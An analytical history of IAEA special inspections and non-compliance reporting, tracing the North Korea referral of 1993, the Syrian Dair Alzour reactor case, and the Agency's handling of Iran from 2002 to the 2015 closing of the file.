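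The waste was a better thing to look for than the plutonium because it was much bulkier. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that reprocessing left about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram. American satellite pictures suggested two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might be keeping it. One was a building that two Agency officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single storey with some military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower level, which landscaping had since hidden. The other was an outdoor site laid out like a waste store the Agency knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. That autumn the North Koreans covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

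Blix first tried to get access to the two sites without a special inspection. North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi, had earlier invited Agency officials to see sites whether or not they were declared. When the two men met in Vienna at the end of November, Blix asked to use that invitation because he thought North Korea would find an informal visit easier to accept. Choi's delegation objected to sampling but did not refuse the visit. North Korea did not give permission, however. In January 1993 Blix raised the possibility of a special inspection, a senior mission went to Pyongyang and an inspection team held nearly two weeks of talks there, but the Agency still did not get access to either site.

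North Korea objected that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and that the Agency had chosen them using information from a third party. These were serious objections. Few governments would want inspectors to enter a military site on the word of an enemy, and the Korean War had ended in an armistice, not a peace treaty. The Board had also pointedly avoided endorsing foreign intelligence a year earlier.

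The Secretariat replied that a military label could not exempt a site from inspection if there was evidence that it mattered to safeguards, and it offered arrangements to protect military secrets. It also said that its doubts had come from its own samples and from North Korea's figures. The second reply is stronger. Pictures from the United States had shown the Secretariat where to look, but it would have had reason to look without them.

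### From request to referral in 51 days

On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested access to further records and to the two sites. The dates below come from the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which Blix sent to all member states on the Board's behalf.

| Day | Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 February | Director General | Requests a special inspection |
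| 6 | 15 February | North Korea | Offers talks in Vienna, but no access |
| 13 | 22 February | Director General | Reports the deadlock to the Board |
| 16 | 25 February | Board | Calls the access "essential and urgent" and asks for a report within a month |
| 31 | 12 March | North Korea | Announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 35 | 16 March | North Korea | Refuses to receive inspection teams |
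| 37 | 18 March | Board | Confirms that the safeguards agreement still applies |
| 38 | 19 March | Director General | Warns that without access he will report non-compliance |
| 50 | 31 March | Director General | Reports non-compliance |
| 51 | 1 April | Board | Finds non-compliance and refers the case |

After the Secretariat concluded that it had no other option, Blix sent a formal request for a special inspection almost two weeks before the Board met, without waiting for its permission. The Board then turned his request into a demand under paragraph 18, the provision for urgent action. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the Agency had never before used that paragraph to insist on a special inspection.

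The February meeting was closed because the Secretariat's experts were presenting confidential safeguards data. They went through the mismatch in detail and then showed the satellite pictures. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the members were "stunned to silence". In 1992 these governments had been unable to agree on a sentence about outside information. Now, a year to the day after their earlier decision, they adopted without a vote a resolution that rested partly on American pictures. They may have found this easier because the Agency's own measurements supported the same conclusion.

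According to some histories, including the one by Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board gave North Korea three months. The Agency's report of April 1993 gives a shorter timetable, in which Blix had to report back within a month. Three months is the notice a state must give before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors while the United States and South Korea were holding their "Team Spirit" military exercise. It had declared a "state of semi-war" the day before. Blix replied the same day that this did not suspend the safeguards agreement. Two days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and would not reconsider until the United States stopped threatening it and the Secretariat returned to "independence and impartiality".

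The safeguards agreement lasts as long as a state is party to the treaty, so it remained binding during the notice period. Blix told North Korea this at once, and the Board confirmed it on 18 March. If the Board had not done so, North Korea could have argued by 1 April that the agreement no longer bound it. At the same meeting the Board asked Blix to report on 31 March, which gave North Korea six days beyond the original one-month deadline.

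In that report, Blix himself used the word "non-compliance" and listed the articles that North Korea was breaking, including the general duty to cooperate and the provisions on special inspections. The next day the Board adopted his conclusion. It also found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material, though it did not find that any had been diverted. The Board made the referral "as required by" Article XII.C and "in accordance with" paragraph 19, wording that suited governments on both sides of the argument about whether referral is compulsory.

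The inspectors never got into the two sites, but Blix's request still changed the case. Before 9 February, the Board was dealing with a technical question about isotopes that experts could have discussed for years. By the end of March, North Korea had refused access that the Board itself had called essential, and members could understand that refusal without technical expertise.

### The Security Council's answer

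Blix told the Council in his briefing that the IAEA would need its backing wherever a state resisted an inspection. On 8 April the Council's members issued a statement encouraging the IAEA to keep talking to North Korea. The UN Security Council (1993) recalled that statement when it adopted resolution 825 on 11 May, day 91. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to a United Nations account. The resolution called on North Korea to comply, asked Blix to continue his consultations and urged other states to help, but it imposed no sanctions.

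A month later, on 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect, but did not open the sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) describes the exchanges over the summer. In August North Korea let inspectors carry out only part of their planned work. At talks in Pyongyang in September, it demanded that the Agency apologise, rescind the Board's resolutions on special inspections and non-compliance, and call the responsible staff to account. The Agency's delegation defended its impartiality and asked to discuss the missing information, but the North Koreans declined.

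Direct talks between the United States and North Korea eventually produced the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze its Yongbyon plants under the agreement, and the IAEA supervised the freeze. The agreement left the history of the plutonium to be settled later. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the IAEA did its own job by detecting, investigating and reporting the problem, and that the failure lay in making North Korea comply. That is a fair assessment, since the Secretariat found the evidence, and the Board reached a verdict quickly and backed the Director General at each stage. But a later Director General considering another such request would also have noticed that North Korea came within a day of leaving the treaty, and that the Agency obtained no samples from either site.

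### Syria: a bombed building and no request

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. By the end of October the Syrians had cleared and levelled the site. In June 2008 ElBaradei told the Board that the Agency had received allegations that the building had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and not yet loaded with fuel. The Agency regretted that nobody had given it the information in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

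Syria allowed one visit, that same month. Samples from the site contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles, and that the uranium came from the weapons that destroyed it. The inspectors asked to return, to see the debris and the building records, and to visit three other places that might be linked to the site. Syria replied that all these places were military, so it had no obligation to provide more. North Korea had made the same argument in 1993, and the Secretariat gave Syria the same answer it had given North Korea.

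Syria had some grounds for resentment. Its accusers were Israel, which had bombed it, and Israel's closest ally, the United States, and nobody alleged that the building had ever contained nuclear fuel. Under the rules in force before 1992, a state normally had to provide a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so an empty reactor might not have been a breach. The Board changed this in February 1992, when it called on states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. At the same session, it reaffirmed special inspections and approved Syria's safeguards agreement, as Simpson (2008) points out in *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*.

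Neither ElBaradei, who left office in November 2009, nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, requested a special inspection, though several people urged them to. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA until 2009, argued in a 2010 article for diplomacy backed by the prospect of special inspections and, if necessary, referral. He cited a February 2009 appeal for an immediate request by three specialists, including Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA. Goldschmidt's successor in that post, Heinonen, made the same appeal soon after leaving it, in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010).

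Amano wrote to Syria's foreign minister in November 2010 to ask for prompt access. The minister promised continued cooperation in February 2011. In April Syria let inspectors into a plant at Homs, which largely resolved a separate question about uranium particles at a small research reactor, but Syria offered nothing on Dair Alzour.

The Secretariat then reached a conclusion without further access and set out its reasoning in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (GOV/2011/30, 2011). Commercial satellite pictures showed that the building's dimensions were comparable to those of the reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures from two member states, taken just after the bombing, showed what looked like a reactor hall, heavy shielding and a pond for used fuel. The Agency bought its own radar image to check them.

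The plumbing was probably the most telling evidence. Syria said that pumps by the river supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away. Before the bombing, however, the pumps were not connected to that plant. They fed the building, and another pipe carried water back to the river, as one would expect for a reactor that needed cooling. The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not need that much cooling. After the bombing, Syria removed part of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. Inspectors had seen the pumps in 2008, so this part of the argument did not depend entirely on pictures from Syria's opponents.

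Other evidence was weaker. The graphite particles were too small to test for purity, and the steel could have come from something other than a reactor. The Secretariat thought it improbable that the uranium came from the bombs, but could not trace its origin. It concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In a footnote, it defended this standard of proof by arguing that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so the Agency has to draw reasonable inferences. It could offer no assessment of the three other locations.

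On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. Seventeen members voted in favour, six voted against, including Russia and China, and eleven abstained. The resolution passed with the support of just under half of the Board's 35 members. Supporters could argue that building a secret reactor was about as serious as a breach of a safeguards agreement can be. The case against referral was that the reactor no longer existed and so threatened nobody. The Council discussed the matter in private in July and took no action. By then its members were divided over the Syrian government's violent suppression of protests.

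North Korea's case took about nine months from the first inconsistencies to referral, including the 51 days after Blix's request. Syria's took three years, counted from ElBaradei's announcement to the Board.

Access improved only in 2024, when inspectors took samples at the three locations they had been asking to see since 2008. President Bashar al-Assad was still in power at the time, but fell that December. Grossi met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus in June 2025, and the new government promised full cooperation. In September 2025 Grossi reported that samples from one of the three locations contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. They had let inspectors return for more samples, and the Agency was planning a visit to Dair Alzour itself. The Agency obtained this access by negotiation,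 without a special inspection.

### Why the Secretariat hesitates to ask

Heinonen counted only two attempts at a special inspection up to 2010, in Romania and North Korea. One explanation is that Directors General are reluctant to request one unless they are sure the Board will agree. Simpson argued in February 2008 that the Agency's credibility would suffer more if the Board turned down a request than if the Agency had never made one. She expected the Board to be cautious, because many members disliked the use of outside intelligence and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had made them nervous.

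Simpson also recalled that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the quarrel over Israel in the General Conference grew so bitter that the United States suspended its membership of the Agency for five months and froze its payments. Blix, then new in the job, reportedly warned that a longer suspension could "cripple our operations". A Director General who took the bombing of a Syrian reactor to the Board risked reopening that quarrel.

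The June 2011 vote supports her explanation. Half of the members would not vote to refer Syria even with a detailed technical case in front of them, and in 2008 or 2009 the Secretariat had much less to show them. Schulte adds that Iran worked within the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries, to control the Movement's joint statements in Vienna and to intimidate delegations that wanted stronger language. He was a party to those disputes, so his account of Iran's conduct calls for some caution, but the 2011 abstentions are consistent with a Board that was hard to lead.

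A Director General who fears the Board will not back him can still make a request. He needs no vote before he asks, and a simple majority can later turn his request into a demand. In 1993 Blix asked first and won the Board's support afterwards. He had better evidence than ElBaradei had in 2008, and Iraq had recently shaken the Board. But the Statute does not require a Director General to wait until he is certain of broad support.

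Heinonen argues instead that most cases never need special inspections. He writes that the Agency could have invoked them in South Korea and Libya, but both states gave it all the access it wanted. The Additional Protocol has also made special inspections less necessary in states that accept it. This explanation fits Syria poorly, because Syria had no Additional Protocol and refused for years to let inspectors return. Milder measures had failed there, which is the situation paragraph 73 describes.

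In Syria's case there was also a practical doubt about what inspectors would find once bulldozers had cleared the site. Heinonen answered that they should also visit the related locations and anywhere else that might hold information about the project. The uranium particles reported in 2025 came from one of those locations, which strengthens his point but does not prove that a request in 2009 would have uncovered them sooner. Syria would very probably have refused, as North Korea had, leaving the Agency with a quicker referral to the Security Council but no samples. Given how the Council treated the 2011 referral, it is hard to be confident that an earlier one would have achieved more.

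### Should the threshold be lower?

At a press conference on 1 November 2010, Herman Nackaerts, who followed Heinonen as head of safeguards, called special inspections "a normal tool" and said that the Agency wanted to "lower the threshold" for using them (*UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'*, Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian, 2010). He thought inspectors should be able to consider one without first having a major case of non-compliance. He would not discuss individual countries. Diplomats and analysts still expected the Agency to hold back in Syria, because tension over Iran was already rising.

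The model agreement supports Nackaerts's view, since paragraph 73 does not require any suspicion of cheating. Heinonen likewise read the "rare occasions" of 1992 as a prediction based on most states complying, not as a limit on the Agency when one does not. But because the only contested request had been to North Korea, any new request would look like an accusation, which gives a Director General another reason not to make one. Using special inspections more often in less dramatic cases might have reduced the stigma, and an inspection that found nothing would then have embarrassed the Secretariat less.

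There are good objections to lowering the threshold. Simpson had already argued that special inspections could not replace the Additional Protocol, because the Board treats the protocol as voluntary. In January 2008 only 86 states had one in force. A government that had declined the protocol could reasonably complain if the Secretariat began using paragraph 73 to get much the same access. Pakistan had made a related point when the Board discussed the 1991 paper, reminding other members that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any change to them needed each state's consent. A lower threshold would also give more influence to the few governments that own good satellites, because their information would often determine where inspectors asked to go.

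The objection about consent is the strongest of these, but it applies more to routine use of special inspections than to a case like Syria's. By late 2010 Syria had kept inspectors away from Dair Alzour for more than two years, and a request to inspect it would have met even a high threshold. Seven months after Nackaerts's press conference, the Board referred Syria to the Security Council based on satellite pictures, water pipes and samples from a single visit.

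## Iran, 2002–2015: the Director General negotiates and the Board judges

ElBaradei and Amano never requested a special inspection in Iran either. From 2002 to 2015 they got most of their access by negotiating with the Iranian government, and what they reported could hasten or delay a Board decision. ElBaradei's critics accused him of shielding Iran, and Amano's accused him of working for the United States.

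### What Iran had not declared

In August 2002 the media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about them a month later, but he did not reach Natanz until February 2003. There he visited a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium) and a commercial plant meant to hold more than 50,000.

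Natanz caused the alarm, but building it in secret was probably not a breach. Iran still followed the old 180-day rule on reporting a new plant's design, and did not accept the stricter 1992 rule until a few days after ElBaradei's visit. In June, he listed less dramatic breaches in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without telling the Agency, and had processed some of it in an undeclared laboratory. Iran replied that the shipment was too small to report because it came to less than one effective kilogram. The amount was indeed only 0.13 effective kilograms, but the Secretariat pointed out that this threshold decides only whether a state must announce an import in advance.

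One of the imported cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said 1.9 kg had leaked through faulty valves. They also claimed to have developed their centrifuges without testing one with uranium, and for months they would not let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts. Inspectors took samples there in August 2003 and found particles of enriched uranium, some of them highly enriched, that did not match Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop. It blamed the highly enriched particles on contaminated parts bought abroad, and the Agency later judged that this was probably true of most of them.

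### "Breaches", but not "non-compliance"

In June 2003 ElBaradei wrote that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations". A diplomat remarked that he had avoided the word "violation", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *IAEA not ready to take Iran to UN*. The Board expressed concern that month but also stopped short of declaring a violation, as Kerr noted in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*. In September the Board said it was "essential and urgent" that Iran correct its failures by the end of October. It had used the same words to North Korea ten years earlier.

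ElBaradei's report of 10 November, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), was much harsher. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and it had secretly separated a little plutonium. ElBaradei wrote that Iran's concealment had continued "until last month" and had led to "breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement, but he did not call this non-compliance.

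ElBaradei had taken legal advice on using the term "non-compliance", according to Findlay's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016). In all earlier cases, the Director General had used the term and the Board had followed him. In 2003 the George W. Bush administration pressed the Secretariat to use it again, expecting this to trigger an automatic referral to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain, which were trying to negotiate a settlement with Iran, did not want a finding yet. The IAEA's legal office concluded that ElBaradei could choose whether and when to report non-compliance and whether to use the term, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same thing.

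The legal office's two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the terms are equivalent, ElBaradei had already made the report that Article XII.C of the Statute requires, and his choice of word should have made no difference. But governments treated the word itself as having consequences. Iran later argued that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". Goldschmidt, who was head of safeguards when ElBaradei wrote the report, calls that claim incorrect in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) and complains that the Agency never officially rebutted it. The best argument for ElBaradei's wording is that it left the Board free to decide when to apply the label.

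Another sentence in the November report caused more anger. ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared work was related to a weapons programme. He added that, given Iran's record of concealment, the Agency would need some time to conclude that the programme was peaceful. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Questions U.N. Findings on Iran's Bid for Nuclear Arms* reported that John Bolton, the senior American official for arms control, called the finding "simply impossible to believe". At the Board's meeting, the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, said that ElBaradei should have written "no proof". According to The Washington Times (2003), ElBaradei called this argument disingenuous and said that the two words meant the same in the Agency's dictionary.

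Brill was right about the wording, because eighteen years of hidden enrichment work is some evidence of a military purpose, even if it falls well short of proof. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2003) cited the phrase as one reason the Board was unlikely to find Iran in non-compliance. Hibbs (2011), in *Amano's Influence and the IAEA Fall Meetings*, goes further, writing that ElBaradei "actively discouraged" the Board from making the finding. ElBaradei was not simply Iran's advocate, though. The Washington Times also reported that he had appeared to tell the Europeans that week that their draft resolution was too weak.

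In its resolution of 26 November, the Board "strongly deplored" Iran's breaches and warned that further serious failures would bring an immediate response, as UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog deplores Iran's breaches, warns of action on future violations* (2003) reported. Iran's foreign ministry said the resolution proved its honesty. Brill said the resolution acknowledged that Iran's past conduct was non-compliance, though the Board had not used that word.

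### Why the referral took until 2006

The delay was mainly due to a bargain that the British, French and German foreign ministers made with Iran in Tehran on 21 October 2003. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and the ministers said that if it did so, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt explains that this was understood to mean the ministers would not seek a referral in November.

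The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Esfahan. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 members, including Russia and China, abstaining. The resolution, published in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), bases the finding on the failures and breaches detailed in the November 2003 report, so the Board had known the facts for 22 months.

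This gave Iran a reasonable complaint. The resolution describes the suspension of enrichment as "voluntary" and "non legally binding", yet Iran prompted the vote by ending part of it. Iran could say that the Board was punishing it for a lawful act. The Board could answer that it had postponed a justified finding in return for the suspension, and that Iran could not expect further delay after ending part of that suspension.

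Even then, the Board put off the referral, saying it would address "the timing and content" of the report to the Security Council later. The United States said it had agreed to wait, in September and again in November, so that Iran could choose diplomacy, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). Support from Russia and China also mattered, because each could veto Council action. Russia had abstained partly because it found some of the resolution's assessments ambiguous, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes winning over both countries as a major American and European aim.

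In January 2006 Iran broke the Agency's seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) lists Cuba, Syria and Venezuela as voting against and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa as abstaining. Ten of the 35 seats had changed hands since September. Among the 25 states on the Board for both votes, Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen moved from abstaining to voting in favour, and none moved the other way. According to Dawn's *IAEA votes for taking Iran issue to UNSC* (2006), the Council would not consider action before ElBaradei's next report in March.

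Waiting 133 days after the finding thus won the support of two states with vetoes, and in December 2006 the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on Iran. If the Board had referred Iran immediately in 2003, the Council might have taken no action, as happened with Syria's referral in 2011. But Iran also learned from the delay that the Board would bargain over a finding, and the delay encouraged the view that the finding was political. DW reported that Javad Vaidi, who led Iran's delegation, said the 2006 resolution had no legal or technical grounds.

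### Libya, South Korea and Egypt

The Board handled three other cases while deciding what to do about Iran. In December 2003, Libya renounced a secret nuclear weapons programme that it had worked on for years. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in unreported laboratory experiments. In Egypt, inspectors found undeclared uranium, thorium and irradiation experiments. The wording in the table comes from Goldschmidt's comparison of ElBaradei's reports.

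| State | Director General's wording | Board's response | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | "breaches of its obligation to comply" (November 2003) | Finding of non-compliance, September 2005 | February 2006 |
| Libya | "in breach of its obligation to comply" (February 2004) | Finding of non-compliance, March 2004 | "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea | Failures to report, "a matter of serious concern" (November 2004) | Chairman's conclusion, no finding | None |
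| Egypt | "repeated failures" to report, "a matter of concern" (February 2005) | Chairman's conclusion, no finding | None |

South Korea and Egypt were close partners of the United States, and Iran was its enemy. The most awkward comparison is with South Korea, whose scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to 77 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual in weapons. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent with centrifuges. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) accuses ElBaradei of repeating the South Korean authorities' explanation without comment and failing to ask whether the work had a military purpose.

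South Korea said in its defence that it had discovered the experiments itself while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, and had told the Secretariat. The experiments were also laboratory-scale. These are good reasons for leniency, but they do not explain why the Board made no report. Libya had also confessed, to something far worse, and the Board reported it while commending its cooperation. By the standard it had applied to Romania in 1992, the Board should have given South Korea a short, polite referral. Goldschmidt calls the South Korean and Egyptian decisions "unfortunate precedents" and attributes the first at least partly to politics.

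The charge that the Board judges by alliance is weaker when applied to Iran. A state that hid an enrichment programme for 18 years and gave inspectors a false story about leaking valves was in non-compliance on any reasonable definition. The votes also did not simply follow alliances. Russia and China, which were on good terms with Iran, voted to refer it, and so did Brazil and Egypt. India's vote is weaker evidence of independent judgement, because India was seeking a nuclear trade agreement with the United States, and the American ambassador in Delhi had warned publicly that a vote for Iran could wreck it. For almost two years the Board's politics helped Iran, because three of Washington's closest allies held up the finding of non-compliance that Washington wanted. The facts supported that finding, but politics helps to explain why the Board made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt.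 Both countries later voted to refer Iran, and South Korea also voted for the finding against it.

Goldschmidt proposes a rule to prevent such differences. The Board would treat any special report on one country as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General expressly said otherwise. He considers the objection that the Secretariat might then hide awkward cases in its yearly report on all states, and replies that it would not risk covering up something that later proved serious. The Libyan precedent supports his proposal, since a referral need not bring any penalty. Findlay is more sceptical of formulas. His earlier study, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that no case had followed the process in the Statute and that flexible statecraft worked better. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board could still decline to make a finding under his rule, but its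 members would have to decline openly, which they avoided doing for South Korea.

### Washington tries to replace ElBaradei

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005. The Bush administration opposed a third, citing an informal rule among large contributors that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. It had also quarrelled with him over Iraq and Iran. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had intercepted dozens of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and searched them for material to use against him. Officials who had read the transcripts told the newspaper they had found no evidence of wrongdoing, although some in the administration thought the calls showed him helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis.

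A Board member can legitimately oppose a Director General's reappointment, and should vote against him if it thinks he is doing the job badly. Listening to his calls is much harder to reconcile with the promise in Article VII not to try to influence him in his duties. Washington found no strong rival candidate and little support among other members, and it dropped its opposition after ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in June 2005. The Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later. That October, he and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

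The appointment rules gave him some protection, since no single member, however powerful, could remove him. But a Director General who wants another term has to keep enough of the Board on his side, and he knows this when he writes about its members or their allies.

### The work plan of August 2007

By the summer of 2007 the Security Council had twice imposed sanctions because Iran would not suspend enrichment. On 21 August ElBaradei's staff and Iran agreed a "work plan" for answering the Agency's remaining questions. They would take up the subjects in turn, including the plutonium experiments, the origin of the centrifuges and a uranium mine. The plan also covered documents, which Iran called forgeries, that appeared to describe work on a warhead. The Agency confirmed that it had no other outstanding questions about Iran's past programme. Once Iran had answered the questions in the plan,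 inspections there would proceed "in a routine manner".

American and European officials objected that the plan did nothing about enrichment, which the Council had ordered Iran to stop. They thought Iran would use the step-by-step timetable to stall, and that its cooperation on old questions would weaken support for new sanctions. The IAEA also made a serious concession by promising that its list of questions was complete, because that meant agreeing in advance to ask nothing more. Some diplomats also complained that ElBaradei had negotiated the terms without consulting the Board.

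ElBaradei answered that Iran had never before agreed to address all the open questions on a schedule, and that the Agency could not turn down a chance to get answers. The Council remained free to impose sanctions, and he said nobody would defend Iran if it used the plan to stall. He spoke openly about his fear of another war like the one in Iraq. The 2005 resolution gave him some support, since the Board had asked him to continue his efforts to resolve the outstanding questions. But the Board had not asked him to decide which questions would remain open, and on that point his critics had the better case. The Board debated the plan in September but did not overrule him.

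In February 2008 ElBaradei reported that most of the older subjects in the plan were no longer outstanding, but Iran gave little beyond a denial on the warhead documents. The plan's list of subjects remained a bargaining tool for years. Hibbs reports that in July 2011 Iran's foreign minister offered Amano better cooperation if the Agency dropped the weapons allegations from the plan.

Schulte, the former American ambassador, made the broader case against ElBaradei in the Washington Institute's *Breaking Stalemates on Iran and Syria at the IAEA* (2009). He wrote that the Director General was "the nuclear watchdog, not the nuclear diplomat". He cited press reports that ElBaradei had withheld his inspectors' assessment of Iran's weapons work, and suggested that, if the reports were true, ElBaradei had done so to protect negotiations. He also pointed out that ElBaradei kept asking Iran for access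 as a voluntary courtesy after the Security Council had required it in 2006 to give the access the Agency requested. Schulte also objected to ElBaradei's insistence on checking the "veracity" of documents that governments supplied.

Schulte was right about the Council's authority, and ElBaradei did not need to leave it unused. The complaint about veracity is much less persuasive, because after the forged Niger documents of 2003 the inspectors had good reason to look for another forgery. A Director General also has to decide when a staff analysis, such as the withheld assessment, is solid enough to send to 35 governments. But if he decides based on how negotiations are going, the Board is judging on evidence that he has filtered for a political purpose.

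### Amano and the annex of November 2011

In July 2009, after several inconclusive rounds of voting, the Board elected Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, to succeed ElBaradei. He won exactly the two thirds he needed, and most developing countries preferred his South African rival. Late in 2010, newspapers published American diplomatic cables obtained by WikiLeaks. In one, from October 2009, the US mission in Vienna reported Amano's assurance that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including appointments and the handling of Iran.

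The cables are American diplomats' accounts of what Amano told them shortly before he took office with their support. According to the same cable, he also warned them that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, and he may have told those countries what they wanted to hear as well. Amano maintained that he was impartial, but from then on Iran could claim that any critical report was written to keep a promise to Washington.

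In September 2011 Amano told the Board that he was "increasingly concerned" about possible weapons work in Iran. Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, wrote that Amano could either give the Board an assessment of the evidence and leave the finding to its members, or declare Iran in non-compliance himself, as Blix had done with North Korea in 1993. Hibbs thought a finding by the Director General would look less political than one made by governments, and that the Board might then act by near consensus. The Board's rules of procedure left room for either course. They require the Director General to bring urgently to the Board's notice "any fact which may require its intervention", and in practice he decides which facts those are.

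Amano chose to give an assessment, and on 8 November he sent the Board a report with a long annex on what the Agency called "possible military dimensions". The annex drew on information from more than ten member states and the Agency's own inquiries. It covered detonators, computer models of an explosion, the design of a missile payload and a steel chamber for explosive tests at the Parchin military base. The Secretariat judged the information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had carried out such work in a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of it might still be going on.

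Iran's ambassador called the report unprofessional and politically motivated, and repeated that the documents were forgeries. Russia complained that the report contained little new and that publishing it would damage negotiations. Many developing countries thought Iran should be able to see the documents used against it, but the governments that supplied them often would not allow this. That is a serious objection about fairness, because Iran could not properly test evidence it had not seen.

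The Agency also faced a legal difficulty in investigating weapons work, because safeguards agreements cover nuclear material and designing a detonator may involve none. ElBaradei told the Board in 2005 that the Agency's authority to investigate such work was "limited". According to Hibbs, officials from some Board members argued in 2011 that neither the Secretariat nor the Board could act on it unless Iran had an Additional Protocol in force, which it did not.

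Amano replied that he had a responsibility to alert the world once the information was strong enough, and that he had no reason to soften it. He said that the Agency had checked the information against several independent sources, and he did not claim that Iran had built a bomb. His best legal argument was that the Security Council had ordered Iran in 2010 to cooperate with the Agency on these questions. If he had kept the evidence to himself, he would have been open to the criticism that Schulte made of ElBaradei. But much of the information was several years old, so it is unclear why the annex came out when it did. If the Secretariat had found the information credible earlier, ElBaradei was too cautious, but if the change came only from the new Director General, that would support Amano's critics.

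On 18 November the Board expressed "deep and increasing concern" by 32 votes to 2, with one abstention. Russia and China voted in favour. The resolution contained no new finding of non-compliance and no new referral. Hibbs had warned in September that governors would take a risk if they made such a finding on evidence the Secretariat rated below "very likely", the rating it had given the Syrian reactor. The wide majority suggests that most governments did not dismiss the annex as American propaganda, though the mild text must also have made the resolution easier to support.

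### Closing the file in 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a "road map" for settling the questions in the 2011 annex. It committed both sides to dated steps, ending with a final assessment by Amano in December. The six powers also undertook to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue", although they would not be able to read the assessment for another five months.

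The arrangement for Parchin drew the most criticism. Iranian technicians took the samples there while the Agency monitored them. Members of the U.S. Congress who opposed the agreement said that Iran was inspecting itself. Amano said that they had misrepresented the procedure, that it met the Agency's technical standards, and that it was confidential like other safeguards arrangements. He visited the site in September.

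His assessment of 2 December was less comforting to Iran than its critics had feared. It concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and continued some of it afterwards, though never beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It reported no credible sign of such work after 2009. Findlay notes that it rejected some of Iran's explanations as implausible and recorded that Iran had not cooperated enough to settle every concern. Amano again avoided the word "non-compliance", and this time did not mention breaches either.

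Findlay found the report "extraordinary" because it recorded that Iran and the Agency had completed the steps in the road map on schedule, rather than assessing whether Iran had complied with its safeguards agreement. The report also gave no sign that inspectors would keep pursuing the unresolved questions. On 15 December the Board adopted by consensus a resolution that "closes the Board's consideration" of the matter, without declaring that Iran had answered everything.

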